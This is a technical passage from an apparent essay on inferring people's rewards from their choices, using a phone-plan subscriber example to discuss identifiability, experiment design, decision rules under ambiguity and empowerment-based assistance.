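A second test is to restore the original rules and see whether the original behaviour returns. The table applies both tests to four subscribers. The company first ignores applications from plan B, then restores the original rules, and finally announces that plan C will replace both plans next month. The assistant predicts behaviour in the final month from the original rates and the rates while applications were being ignored. Each pair of rates lists plan A first, then plan B.

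| Subscriber | Plan B while applications fail | After the original rules return | Final month, predicted | Final month, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stays the same | 40% | 20%, 75% | 52.9%, 40% | 52.9%, 40% |
| Finds applying worse by 1 unit while the company ignores the form | 19.7% | 20%, 75% | 75.4%, 19.7% | 52.9%, 40% |
| Comes to like plan B more by 1 unit, permanently | 40% | 29.5%, 64.2% | 52.9%, 40% | 52.9%, 40% |
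| Hides their preference for plan A throughout | 75% | 20%, 75% | 20%, 75% | 20%, 75% |

The third environment detects the subscriber who resents being ignored. Returning to the original rules doesn't, because the resentment ends when the company starts acting on applications again. The earlier check on plan A would also miss this subscriber. While applications from plan B fail, the subscriber applies in 8.2% of months on plan A, exactly the rate the wrong reward predicts.

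The results are reversed for the subscriber who comes to like plan B. In the final month, the subscriber gets the same extra satisfaction from keeping as from applying, so it doesn't affect the choice. After the original rules return, it makes the subscriber less eager to leave plan B. Neither test detects the subscriber who consistently hides their preference.

A failed test also doesn't show what went wrong. The subscriber may have changed their mind about the plans, or may now doubt that applications work. Liu and Lin make the same point about their statistical test, which can reject the assumption of a common reward but can't distinguish a violation of that assumption from other errors in the model. With only just enough data to determine the reward, the model always fits, so the test can't fail.

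Returning to the original rules would also fail to show whether the subscriber's true reward had changed into the rival reward, because they would behave exactly the same under those rules with either one. Only a different environment, such as the final month, could reveal the change.

The subscriber's reward may also change for reasons unrelated to the experiment. Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to how the person's reward would have changed if the system had done nothing. An assistant can estimate that change by randomly keeping some subscribers on the original rules throughout. If their application rates change as much as the other subscribers' do, the experiment probably wasn't the cause.

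A third test is to randomise the order of the experiments. Some subscribers could face failed applications from plan B first and from plan A later, with the original rules in between, while others face them in the reverse order. If the first experiment leaves people with a habit or a suspicion, they will respond differently to a change depending on whether it came first or second. The time of year could also cause a difference, so the assistant still needs the group that stays on the original rules. Randomising the order can't reveal a reaction that disappears as soon as each experiment ends, or one that comes from knowing that the assistant is watching.

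## Which preferences stay hidden whatever the assistant changes?

Some features of the subscriber's preferences would stay hidden even if the subscriber never reacted to being studied, their reward never changed, and the assistant could repeat its experiments any number of times.

Amin and Singh's distinction from the first section helps sort these features. An experimenter can remove experimental unidentifiability by trying the right environment, but representational unidentifiability would remain in every possible environment. Amin and Singh argue that the representational kind is in some ways "superficial" and that researchers should ignore it.

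However, their idea of "every possible environment" keeps the list of situations fixed and considers only one person at a time. The first features below are representational, but some of them stop being superficial once an assistant goes beyond those two limits.

### A constant added to every reward

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change a person's behaviour. Amin and Singh call this constant a "background" reward, which the person gets whatever they do.

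The constant is superficial for an assistant that only helps the subscriber choose between plans A and B, but it matters if the subscriber might leave. In an earlier section, the assistant offered subscribers something worth 4 units to leave the company for good, and 14.4% of those on plan A accepted. If every month with the company were worth one unit less, V(A) would be two units lower (because β is 0.5) and 55% would accept.

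But the assistant has to know how good the exit is for the subscriber, because choices only show that one option is better than another. To find out whether the subscriber is doing well or badly in absolute terms, the assistant has to ask them or look at how their life is going.

### The unit of reward, and comparisons between people

Doubling every reward and the noise scale σ leaves behaviour unchanged. For one person, this is only a choice of unit, which Amin and Singh compare to counting in dollars or cents. The choice usually doesn't affect other results either. For instance, Hao and colleagues note that fixing the noise scale at 1 doesn't change which discount factors fit, provided their assumptions only set combinations of rewards equal to zero.

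The unit matters when an assistant serves two people. Suppose two subscribers get the same satisfaction from everything, but the second has a noise scale of 2, perhaps because more happens in their life that the assistant can't see. The second subscriber applies in 33.5% of months on plan A and 63.2% on plan B. An assistant that sets σ to 1 for everyone would conclude that keeping plan A for a month is worth 2.667 units more than keeping plan B to the first subscriber, but only 1.333 more to the second. If it could give only one of them a place on plan A, it would choose the first, although both want the place equally.

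The opposite mistake is also possible. Two people could behave identically in every experiment while one of them feels everything ten times as strongly.

Amin and Singh's standard way of writing a reward gives the worst situation 0 and the best situation 1. For one person, this scale is only a convention. If an assistant used it to compare people, it would assume that everyone's best and worst situations are equally far apart in value. Someone who is mildly bored by plan B would then count as much as someone who can't work without plan A.

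The assistant can't solve this problem by measuring preferences in money. It could find that both subscribers would pay $27 a month to have plan A instead of plan B. But $27 may mean much more to the poorer of the two, and an assistant that compared them in dollars would tend to favour the rich. Each person's choices show how much money they would give up for plan A, but not how their satisfaction compares with the other person's. If a third person had to choose which of them to help, the choice would reveal only that person's own view of how the two compare.

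Other evidence can help, such as people's incomes, how much they say a bad month upsets them, or signs of distress. But the assistant would still need a moral judgement about how to weigh people whose answers it can't put on a common scale. An assistant that works for a family or a city can't avoid this judgement, though one that works for a single person mostly can.

### Complete indifference

Someone who likes every situation equally could do anything and still be taking a best action, because every action is equally good for them. Any behavior an experimenter observes is therefore consistent with complete indifference, and more experiments can't rule it out.

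Amin and Singh also point out that an indifferent person may happen to behave exactly like someone with strong preferences. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would therefore mistake the person with strong preferences for an indifferent one. They require their own algorithm to be right only about people who aren't indifferent, and accept any output for the rest.

The problem disappears under the noisy choice rule, because an indifferent subscriber would apply in half of all months on each plan. Application rates of 20% and 75% therefore rule out indifference. If a person chooses without noise, a tiny payment can test for indifference, since someone who likes money and is indifferent between two plans will switch for a cent. The payment works because money lies outside the original list of situations.

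Even without such a test, an assistant can safely assume that people care. An indifferent person loses nothing if the assistant works hard to satisfy preferences they don't have, but treating someone's real preferences as arbitrary could do a lot of harm.

### Rewards that depend on what happens next

So far the reward has depended only on the situation and the action. It may also depend on the next situation. For example, a subscriber might enjoy hearing that an application has succeeded. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) studies rewards of this form, written r(s,a,s'), where s' is the next situation.

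With such rewards, potential shaping survives every change in the transition probabilities. Add βΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, and suppose that the new values are V − Φ. The expression inside the recursion becomes

Σ P(s'|s,a)[r(s,a,s') + βΦ(s') − Φ(s) + β(V(s') − Φ(s'))] = Σ P(s'|s,a)[r(s,a,s') + βV(s')] − Φ(s).

The terms in Φ(s') cancel whatever the transition probabilities are. The value of every action in a situation then falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so V − Φ solves the recursion and the choice probabilities don't change. The argument works in every environment, as long as β stays the same.

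This is consistent with the earlier theorem that two environments can be enough to identify the reward, because that theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the situation and the action. In such a reward, the shaping term has to be the average βΣP(s'|s,a)Φ(s') − Φ(s) to go undetected, and this average changes with the transition probabilities. One fixed reward can't contain both versions of the average, so the second environment exposes the term. A reward that also depends on the next situation, s', can contain the term separately for each outcome, so the average changes with the transition probabilities while the reward stays fixed.

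The rival reward from earlier sections is therefore possible again. The failed applications ruled it out on the assumption that a refused application feels the same as a successful one, and the table is built without that assumption.

| What happens this month | True reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps plan A | 2.667 | 1.163 |
| Applies on plan A and gets plan B | 2.785 | −0.223 |
| Keeps plan B | 0 | 0 |
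| Applies on plan B and gets plan A | −0.405 | 1.099 |
| Applies on plan B and the company ignores it | −0.405 | −0.405 |

Both columns now predict application rates of 20% and 75% under the original rules, and 10.4% and 40% when applications from plan B fail. They differ in when the satisfaction arrives. The rival subtracts 3.008 units from each month on plan A and adds 1.504 units to the month before, when the subscriber learns that they will have plan A. With a discount factor of 0.5, the subscriber values 3.008 units next month the same as 1.504 units now.

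Replacing both plans with plan C doesn't help either. A chance of plan C worked like a lower discount factor earlier, but it only changes where actions lead. The subscriber still discounts next month by 0.5, so the cancellation still works. The assistant would need to observe people with the same reward and a different β.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that when rewards depend on the outcome, a person's choices in one environment reveal at most each action's average reward over its possible outcomes, and that if an action's transition probabilities then change, its new average reward could be anything. In the subscriber's case, no application had failed before the experiment, so the old records held no evidence of how a failure would feel.

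As with the original rival, the difference matters to an assistant mainly if it discounts the future differently from the subscriber.

Comparisons of short clips would distinguish the two rewards. In the earlier comparison between applying on plan A and keeping plan B, the subscriber would choose the first clip 94% of the time under the true reward and 44% of the time under the rival. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people choose between clips by adding up the rewards in each, with the usual noise, comparisons of clips of any length reveal the reward of every possible step. Comparisons of complete histories from the starting point would leave some potential shaping hidden.

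### Things the person can't influence

An exogenous variable is a part of the situation, such as the weather, that changes over time regardless of what the person does. Rolland and colleagues prove that with such a variable, no number of environments can identify the reward, even up to a constant.

To see why, split each situation s into an exogenous part e and everything else. Let P(e'|e) be the chances that e is followed by e'. Now add to the reward any function h(e) that depends only on the exogenous part, and define H(e) as the total discounted satisfaction that this adds:

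H(e) = h(e) + β Σ P(e'|e)H(e').

If V were the old values, the new ones are V + H. The expression inside the recursion becomes

r(s,a) + h(e) + β Σ P(s'|s,a)[V(s') + H(e')] = r(s,a) + β Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s') + H(e).

Every action in a situation gains the same H(e), so the choice probabilities stay the same. The variable may follow different probabilities in another environment, which would change H, but H would still be the same for every action, so the same h stays hidden in every environment. Rolland and colleagues reach this result by showing that their rank test always fails. Each value of the variable has its own free constant, so a variable with ten values hides nine differences in addition to the usual constant.

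Suppose the phone network is slow in half of all months, at random, and that slow months are 2 units worse for the subscriber on either plan. Even if the company made the network slow for a year and then fast for a year, the subscriber would still apply in 20% and 75% of months. If the subscriber disliked slow months more on plan A than on plan B, the assistant could detect that difference, but not how much the subscriber dislikes slow months on both plans.

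The preference becomes visible once the subscriber's own choice can affect the variable. Suppose the company offers subscribers a button, one time only. It tells some that pressing it guarantees a fast network next month, and truthfully tells others that it does nothing. For the first group, pressing raises the chance of a fast month from 50% to 100%, which is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 units today after discounting. The log odds of pressing are therefore 0.5 higher in that group. If half of the second group press the button, 62% of the first group will. Dividing this difference in log odds by β and by the change in probability recovers the 2 units.

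This doesn't contradict the corollary, because the network is no longer exogenous. In Amin and Singh's terms, a preference about an exogenous variable is experimentally hidden, since we can imagine an environment that would reveal it by giving the person control over that variable. If nobody can ever give the person that control, the preference stays hidden.

The missing part may not matter for predicting the person's own choices. Rolland and colleagues simulated a walker on a 100-square grid with wind that pushed it one extra step. They could never fully recover the reward, but after observing walkers under four wind patterns, they could predict how one would behave under any other pattern.

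An assistant may control something that people can't, such as a building's heating or the speed of a network. It could vary this for years, see no change in anyone's choices, and wrongly conclude that nobody minds. It should give people some control over the variable or ask them about it.

People's efforts to protect themselves also provide evidence. Suppose the subscriber can buy a pass that makes a slow month just as good as a fast one. If they pay $20 for it, slow months must be at least $20 worse for them than fast ones. But to conclude this, the assistant has to assume the pass removes the whole problem.

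Assumptions about the form of the reward can also fill the gap. Rolland and colleagues used one to recover the reward in the earlier section's investment model, even though productivity was exogenous. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum in which productivity matters only through sales, which already rules out a firm that likes high productivity for its own sake.

### Situations that never come up

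If a situation can't arise in any environment the assistant can create, the person's choices are consistent with any reward for that situation. Skalse and colleagues distinguish unreachable steps, which the person could take only from a situation they can never get to, from impossible steps, which couldn't happen even if the person were in the situation where the step would begin. Watching the person's choices reveals nothing about the reward for either kind of step. Asking them to compare clips can reveal the reward for an unreachable step, because people can judge a clip of a situation they will never be in, although they may judge it badly.

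In Amin and Singh's experiments, the experimenter can build walls in a maze but can't make a single step carry the mouse from a bottom corner to a top one. Similarly, a phone company can offer a new plan, but an assistant that advises on emigration or having children can't let someone try both lives and then go back.

An assistant needs to know the reward of a situation that its advice could bring about for the first time, but not of one that will never occur. According to Skalse and colleagues, when the reachable situations in two environments are very different, the rewards an algorithm infers for the new situations depend mostly on its built-in assumptions.

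Those assumptions can be reasonable. If the subscriber's reward from a plan depends only on its price, data allowance and coverage, the assistant can estimate the weight of each from existing plans and predict how much the subscriber would like a new one. This fails if the new plan has a feature that no existing plan has. People already in the new situation are also useful evidence if they are similar enough to the person the assistant is advising.

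### The shape of the noise

Almost every calculation so far has assumed Gumbel noise to turn choice probabilities into units of reward. Without this assumption, the fall in applications from 75% to 40% shows that applying has become less attractive, but not by how much. The assistant could still conclude that the subscriber prefers being on plan A next month, but it couldn't tell how strong that preference is.

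*Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models* (Norets and Tang, 2014) shows that when the distribution of the noise is unknown, many rewards fit the observed choices, even if the researcher makes assumptions about the reward's form.

They illustrated this with Rust's bus-engine model, generating the choice probabilities from a known reward and Gumbel noise. When they treated the noise distribution as unknown but assumed the reward was linear in mileage, the identified set included parameters five times as large as the true ones. Without the linearity assumption, it included rewards that differed from the true ones by a factor of more than 1,000. Yet for most mileages, predictions about engine replacement under new conditions changed little.

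The discount factor, β, is even harder to identify. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* explains, in discussing Norets and Tang's work, that a researcher who assumes only that the noise is continuous and drawn afresh each period can't rule out any β between 0 and 1. The methods for finding β compare how much the attractiveness of actions changes, and the observed probabilities don't determine those amounts if the noise can have any shape.

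Predictions aren't always as robust as they were for the buses. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) relaxed the same assumption in a model of when people who are ill see a doctor or take time off work, and the predictions became more uncertain as well as the parameters. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* gives a reason why the noise matters more in repeated choice than in one-off choice. The noise distribution also describes what people don't yet know about their own future, so it affects how much they value being able to choose later.

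Payments can recover much of the missing information. Suppose the company makes one-off, unexpected offers of different sums for applying today, or charges a one-off fee. Each sum makes applying more or less attractive by a known number of dollars, without changing what subscribers expect later. The share of people who apply at each sum therefore traces out the noise distribution directly. The table shows the application rates for subscribers on plan A under Gumbel noise, and under normal noise that gives the same rates at $0 and $13.86.

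| One-off payment for applying today | Gumbel noise | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| −$20 (a fee) | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| $0 | 20% | 20% |
| $13.86 | 50% | 50% |
| $40 | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| $60 | 99.0% | 99.7% |

The payments have to vary widely, because the two distributions differ mostly where people almost always or almost never apply. Even at a fee of $20, the assistant would need about 600 observations to tell the two rates apart.

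The assistant can learn some things without knowing the distribution of the noise. For example, it can search for a payment today that raises applications on plan A by as much as the earlier offer of $10 next month to anyone then on plan B. That payment is $5, so the discount factor must be 5/10, whatever the shape of the noise. Similarly, when applications from plan B fail, a payment of $15.04 for applying would bring the application rate back from 40% to 75%. The chance of getting plan A next month was therefore worth $15.04 today.

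This approach assumes that each dollar is worth the same to the subscriber. If the sixtieth dollar is worth less than the first, the curve mixes the shape of the noise with the declining value of money. Comparing payments at different dates also has the weakness described earlier, that people can save or borrow.

Other kinds of variation can replace payments. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* reports that Aguirregabiria showed in 2010 how to recover the noise distribution for people who choose between two actions before an end date. Blevins extended this in 2014 to people who also choose quantities, such as how much to invest. Aguirregabiria's result needs particular assumptions about the reward, so an assistant that can offer its own payments is in a better position.

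### Well-being that affects no choice

All the preferences above could affect choices under the right conditions. A person's well-being may also depend on things that don't influence their choices under any conditions. Suppose late-night notifications on plan B disturb the subscriber's sleep. If the subscriber hasn't noticed the connection, they have a false belief, and telling them may change what they do. But they may know that the notifications disturb their sleep and still give this no weight when they choose a plan, even though they feel worse every day.

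Let w(s,a) be the person's well-being and r(s,a) the reward that drives their choices. The action values depend on r and not on w, so the person's choices are consistent with any function w. Changing the transition probabilities, options or payments wouldn't make the choices depend on w. Giving the subscriber a button wouldn't help either, because they would press it to avoid a slow network, which they mind, but not to stop the notifications.

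Amin and Singh's distinction concerns different rewards that explain the same behaviour, so it doesn't cover this case, where the assistant may know the reward perfectly. The assistant can ignore w if its only purpose is to help people get what they choose, but if it should also make their lives go better, it needs more than a complete record of their choices.

Experiments are still useful here, but the assistant has to measure something other than choices. It could assign willing subscribers to the two plans at random and compare their sleep, health or daily ratings of how they feel. Ratings are hard to compare, since one person's 7 may be another's 5, and people's standards may shift as they get used to a plan. Having each subscriber try both plans and comparing their own ratings avoids the first problem but not the second.

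## How much must an assistant identify in order to help?

An assistant can often make the right decision without knowing the whole reward. If the same decision is best under every reward in the identified set, the assistant doesn't need to know which reward is true. For example, the unidentified constant in the subscriber's reward never affects which of the two plans suits them better.

### What the data leave open and what the task tolerates

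Skalse and colleagues turn this idea into a general test. Let F(r) be the data that a reward r would produce, and G(r) the answer the assistant needs, such as the best action in each situation. The data are good enough for the task if any two rewards with the same F also have the same G. The assistant can then use any reward that fits the data.

The same test compares two kinds of data. The first kind is at least as informative as the second if it distinguishes every pair of rewards that the second does. Often each kind distinguishes some pairs that the other doesn't, and Skalse and colleagues prove that combining them then narrows down the reward further than either does alone. In the failed-applications experiment, for instance, neither the records from before the announcement nor those from after it determine V(A) − V(B), but together they do.

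The choice probabilities don't determine V(A) − V(B), so no algorithm can recover it from them alone.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that almost all the data sources they study are good enough to find the best behaviour in one fixed environment. The exception is error-free comparisons, which reveal only how a person ranks outcomes and so can fail when outcomes are random. If a person ranks plan A above plan B and plan B above plan C, the assistant still doesn't know whether they would give up plan B for an even chance of A or C.

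### Two decisions about one subscriber

Consider an assistant that has only watched the subscriber, and that knows β = 0.5 and σ = 1. The subscriber is on plan B. The assistant is weighing two proposals:

- The company pays a bonus worth one unit for every month in which the subscriber keeps plan B.
- The company moves the subscriber to plan A at once, without a form, and they stay there for good.

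The table compares the proposals under the true reward and under the rival reward, which fits the same records. Gains are changes in total discounted satisfaction.

| | True reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Application rate on plan A with the bonus | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Application rate on plan B with the bonus | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| Gain from the bonus | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gain from the permanent move | 2.56 | −0.45 |
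| Ranking, best first | Move, bonus, no change | Bonus, no change, move |

The assistant can predict the subscriber's response to the bonus without an experiment, because the response to a known payment is the same under every reward in the identified set. It can also tell that the bonus is a wasteful gift, since the company would pay an average of 0.76 units, discounted at the subscriber's rate, to make the subscriber 0.51 units better off. Giving the subscriber the same money unconditionally would be better under either reward.

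An assistant unwilling to assume anything more about the reward did need an experiment before making the permanent move. Keeping plan A forever is worth 2.667/(1 − 0.5) = 5.33 under the true reward and 1.163/(1 − 0.5) = 2.33 under the rival reward. Staying on plan B with the freedom to switch is worth 2.77 under both. An assistant that believed the rival reward was the true one would therefore refuse a move that would raise the value to the subscriber from 2.77 to 5.33.

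Predicting behaviour doesn't help here. After the move, the subscriber has no choices left to make, so both rewards predict the same behaviour, but they still differ on whether the subscriber is better off.

Small changes to the proposal remove the disagreement. If the subscriber had to apply in the ordinary way this month and then keep plan A forever, the loss would be 0.51 under both rewards. If the subscriber were already on plan A and were locked into it, the loss would be 0.45 under both. These versions only remove options, and an assistant can evaluate the effect of that from its records, as earlier sections showed. The immediate move, however, replaces a month on plan B with a month on plan A, and the subscriber never compares those two months directly when making ordinary choices.

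The assistant doesn't need to know the exact reward even for the immediate move. Under any reward that fits the records, the gain is

V(A) − V(B) − 0.446,

so the assistant only has to find out whether V(A) − V(B) exceeds 0.446. In the failed-applications experiment, that is the same as asking whether the application rate on plan B falls below 70.6%. The true rate is 40%, so one month's records from about 20 similar subscribers would usually settle the question. Measuring V(A) − V(B) to within 0.25 would take about 1,000.

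### Known additions, changed consequences and welfare

Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a general test for whether past behaviour determines the effect of a new policy. For a policy that changes only where actions lead, the test amounts to the following. Two rewards that fit the old behaviour differ by a shaping term built from some function h. They predict the same new behaviour if that difference is also a shaping term under the new rules, perhaps built from another function g:

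h(s) − β Σ P(s'|s,a)h(s') = g(s) − β Σ P₂(s'|s,a)g(s') for every situation and action.

The researcher can forecast behaviour if a suitable g exists for every h, but most changes to the transition probabilities don't meet this condition.

Forecasting welfare is harder still. Switching from one reward to the other raises the old values by h and the new values by g, so the two rewards agree about the gain only if g = h. A known payment meets this condition because it doesn't change the transition probabilities. When a policy does change them, g differs from h for at least one h, so the welfare effect remains undetermined in at least one situation.

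After some changes, an assistant can predict behaviour but not welfare. If a new job made everything about the phone plans matter twice as much to the subscriber, both rewards would predict application rates of 5.6% on plan A and 90.4% on plan B. But the advantage of being on plan A would grow by 3.09 units under the true reward and by 0.09 under the rival, because doubling the reward also doubles the unknown h.

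The earlier entry-subsidy example shows how large the errors can be. In the version Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulate, entering the market costs 9, staying active has a fixed cost of 5.5 a period, and leaving brings in 10 from selling equipment (the scrap value). Researchers seldom have data on all three, so they often set one to zero. The table shows the results of doing this when demand is at its middle level and the firm is out of the market.

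| | Truth | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost of entering | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entering, no subsidy | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| With a subsidy of 0.9 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| With a subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% |
| Gain to the firm from the 10% subsidy | 5.4 | −0.3 | 88.8 |

The true value of both subsidies is 0.9. The forecasts agree when the researcher states the subsidy as an amount, but disagree when the researcher uses a percentage. In the middle column, the estimated entry cost has the wrong sign, so a subsidy acts as a tax in the model.

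The same problem affects Rust's study of bus engines. Rust varied the cost of replacing an engine to see how many engines the company would buy at each cost. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if the cost changes by a percentage, as when mechanics' wages rise, the data don't determine the answer without Rust's extra assumptions about costs. Adding a known amount to the cost would avoid the problem.

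Forecasts about changed transition probabilities can still be reliable when the change affects only how often known rewards occur. In the entry example, the researcher knows how profits depend on demand, and the firm can't influence demand. When the researcher makes all three levels of demand equally likely, every version of the model predicts the same new entry rate (87.0%) and the same gain to the firm (1.35). Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most published forecasts about changed transition probabilities are of this kind, so they are sound if the assumed form of the reward is right.

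An assistant could use this exception too. If it knew how much the subscriber disliked each extra dollar on the bill, and that dislike was the same on both plans, it could work out the effect of more volatile prices without knowing how the subscriber felt about anything else.

### Acting well in a new environment

An assistant that has seen a person in two environments may have to act for them in a third. Rolland and colleagues prove that it can do so without fully identifying the person's reward if watching them in the third environment would teach it nothing new about that reward. In that case, all the rewards consistent with the earlier behaviour must lead to the same behaviour in the third environment, since otherwise watching would rule some of them out. The assistant can therefore use any of them.

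The test uses the table of coefficients from an earlier section. Adding a third environment adds n unknown values, one for each situation. If the table's rank also rises by exactly n, the new equations only determine those values, and the first two environments are enough. If it rises by more than n, the third environment would add information about the reward.

The same reasoning shows why the failed applications couldn't be predicted from records under the original phone rules. With one environment, there are no equations to compare, so the rank is 0. Adding a second raises it to 3, which is more than the number of plans.

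Rolland and colleagues applied their test to two problems with exogenous variables, where no number of environments can identify the reward. In their model of a firm's investment, observing the firm's behaviour at productivity volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 was enough to predict its behaviour at a volatility of 0.6.

The other problem was the walker in the wind from the previous section. Four wind patterns were enough there, and more added nothing. The researchers suspect that the number needed depends on how many directions the wind can blow.

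They also ask whether watching people with two different discount factors in one environment is enough to predict what someone with a third would do. They prove that it is if the environment has an action that commutes with all the others, meaning that doing it before or after another action leads to the same place with the same probabilities. Keeping a phone plan is such an action. Prediction can work without this condition, as it did in a grid whose edges break it, but it fails in one of their examples with non-commuting actions.

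These results cover an assistant that makes the person's own choices for them, with the same options and the same patience. An assistant can rely on the recovered reward to walk the grid on someone's behalf, but not to decide whether to put up a windbreak. That decision depends on how much the person minds the wind itself, which is the part of the reward that remained unidentified.

### Choosing when several rewards fit

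When the rewards that fit a person's choices have different implications and the assistant can't run another experiment, it can still calculate how much the differences matter. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on quantities such as average welfare, and uses mild assumptions to tighten them.

A mild assumption can settle the decision about the permanent move. If the assistant assumes only that the subscriber doesn't enjoy filling in the form on plan B, V(A) − V(B) must be at least 2.20 and the gain from the move at least 1.75, so every remaining reward favours the move.

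If the assistant made the same assumption about plan A, it would conclude that the gain is at most 2.33. The true gain is 2.56, because the subscriber slightly enjoys applying on plan A. The assistant would still make the right decision, so an assistant should worry most about assumptions that could reverse its choice.

If an assistant knows only that V(A) − V(B) lies between 0 and 4, the move could leave the subscriber anywhere from 0.45 worse off to 3.55 better off.

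**The assistant could act only where all the rewards agree.** This rule would approve the bonus and reject the move. With this rule, no action the assistant takes would be a mistake under any reward that fits the data. It resembles Bernheim and Rangel's cautious rule for people whose own choices conflict. But a single far-fetched reward can block a proposal that is good under almost all the others. Here, inaction deprives the subscriber of 2.56 units. The rule makes most sense when the assistant's mistakes would be hard to undo and leaving things alone is tolerable.

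**Maximising the worst case** means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best, so unlike the previous rule, this one always gives an answer. It also limits the damage if the least favourable reward is true. In this example, the assistant again rejects the move, giving up a possible gain of 3.55 to avoid a possible loss of 0.45. Without limits on V(A) − V(B), the move's worst case would be infinitely bad, so the answer depends heavily on where the assistant sets them.

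A variant, minimax regret, compares options by how far each could fall short of the best one. Moving could turn out 0.45 worse than staying, but staying could turn out 3.55 worse than moving, so minimax regret favors moving. This rule is less cautious, but the extreme rewards still determine the choice.

An assistant that **averages over a prior** assigns each reward a probability and picks the option with the highest average gain. If it considers all values of V(A) − V(B) between 0 and 4 equally likely, the average gain from the move is 1.55. If it considers only the true reward and the rival, it should approve the move if it gives the true reward a probability of at least 15%. Unlike the other rules, this one weights each possible gain or loss by its likelihood.

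Its weakness is that the relative probabilities within the identified set come entirely from the assistant's starting beliefs. Every observation supports two rewards equally if they predict the same choices, so their relative probabilities never change. If the assistant starts out believing the rival is ten times as likely as the true reward, it will still believe so no matter how many ordinary records it sees.

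A method without an explicit prior can still rely on an implicit one. Ng and Russell's early method chooses the reward under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Rawat and Rust report that Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, found that this method gives the same answer as a prior that favours rewards with few non-zero entries. A user of the method might not realise they had made this assumption.

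The assistant could offer the move and let the subscriber decide. If the answer were as noisy as their other choices, they would accept 93% of the time under the true reward and 39% under the rival. Their answer would therefore help distinguish the two rewards, and asking would also protect a well-informed subscriber from an unwanted lock.

Asking the person takes up their time, and an assistant that asks about everything isn't much help. False beliefs, impulses or distrust of the company can also distort the answer, as they can any other choice. Some decisions can't wait for an answer. Asking is most valuable when the rewards that fit the person's choices would lead to different actions, a lot is at stake, and the person understands what the options would be like.

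### Helping without inferring a reward

A different proposal is to increase a person's control over what happens and leave the goals to them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops an assistant that aims for empowerment, measured by how much knowing the person's current action improves predictions of the situations that follow. In one illustration, the assistant moves an obstacle out of someone's way, so they can reach more places even if it doesn't know where they are going.

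The measure is the mutual information between the person's action and a future situation. It is zero if the future is the same whatever the person does, and high if different actions lead to clearly different futures. The assistant adds up this quantity over time, giving less weight to later periods, and tries to maximise the total. The measure is based on what the person tends to do, whereas most earlier work used the greatest influence they could have. The method did better than earlier ones in a grid with obstacles and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

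This approach needs no prior over rewards and no model of how the person makes decisions. It also reflects the fact that a consistent person never gains from losing an option, which is true throughout the identified set. An empowering assistant would object to the failed applications because they leave someone on plan B with no control over their plan.

The paper also proves that empowerment guarantees a minimum level of reward, on average, when the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that the person follows a noisy choice rule, that they can eventually reach every situation, and that their possible rewards are spread evenly over all situations. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because people agree that many situations are bad, and control over which bad situation to be in isn't worth much. The guarantee is also an average over possible rewards, so it may not hold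 for a particular person.

The phone plans show how far control and well-being can diverge. If we count only next month's plan, the subscriber's empowerment is 0.72 bits on plan A and 0.81 bits on plan B. The permanent move would reduce empowerment to zero, so an empowering assistant would reject the move even though it would make the subscriber 2.56 units better off.

Empowerment is higher on plan B only because the subscriber's choices are less predictable there. When the result of every action is certain, the mutual information equals the entropy of the person's choices, which is greatest when they take each action equally often. Someone who always knows what they want and always gets it therefore has no empowerment by this measure. The bonus for keeping plan B would raise empowerment from 0.81 to almost exactly 1 bit by bringing the application rate close to half, even though the subscriber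 could reach only the same plans as before.

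## How should an assistant choose its experiments?

An assistant can usually choose among several experiments, each of which takes up people's time or leaves them worse off for a while. The assistant has to decide which experiment to run next, how much data to collect, and when an answer isn't worth the burden on people.

### Ruling out as many rewards as possible

The unrestricted experimenter described earlier could make any action lead to any situation. Amin and Singh also consider a more realistic experimenter, who has a fixed set of environments and can try only a few of them.

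Their method keeps track of all the rewards that fit the behaviour seen so far. For each available environment, the experimenter works out how much the person's least informative response would shrink this set, then picks the environment where it would shrink the most. Suppose 12 rewards remain. An environment where six of them lead to one behaviour and six to another rules out six whatever the person does, while an environment where eleven lead to the same behaviour might rule out only one.

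The rule is greedy, meaning that it looks only one experiment ahead. It still does well because experiments have diminishing returns (a property called submodularity): the more rewards the experimenter has already ruled out, the fewer any given environment can add. Let M be the volume of rewards that the best possible plan could guarantee to rule out with n experiments. Each greedy choice closes at least 1/n of the remaining gap to M, so after B experiments the gap is at most

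M(1 − 1/n)^B ≤ M e^(−B/n).

To come within 1% of the best five-experiment plan, for example, the greedy rule needs at most 24 experiments.

Amin and Singh tested the rule on a simulated animal in a 10-by-10 maze. One square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. The experimenter could only add or remove walls, and saw which way the animal would go from every square. The table shows the largest error in the inferred reward of any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

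| Mazes observed | Largest error |
|---|---|
| The best single maze | Above 5 |
| 25 random mazes | 0.97 |
| 16 mazes chosen by the greedy rule | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes chosen by the greedy rule | 0.27 |

The first row is the best result from 100 different mazes and several settings of the inference method, so the problem wasn't an unlucky maze. Even an error of 0.97 could mean that the learner missed one of the smaller rewards almost entirely. The greedy rule was still improving at that point, but the random methods had stopped, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no further information.

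In practice, the experimenter can't calculate these volumes exactly. Amin and Singh's program compared ten candidate mazes in each round, using 1,000 rewards sampled from those that still fitted.

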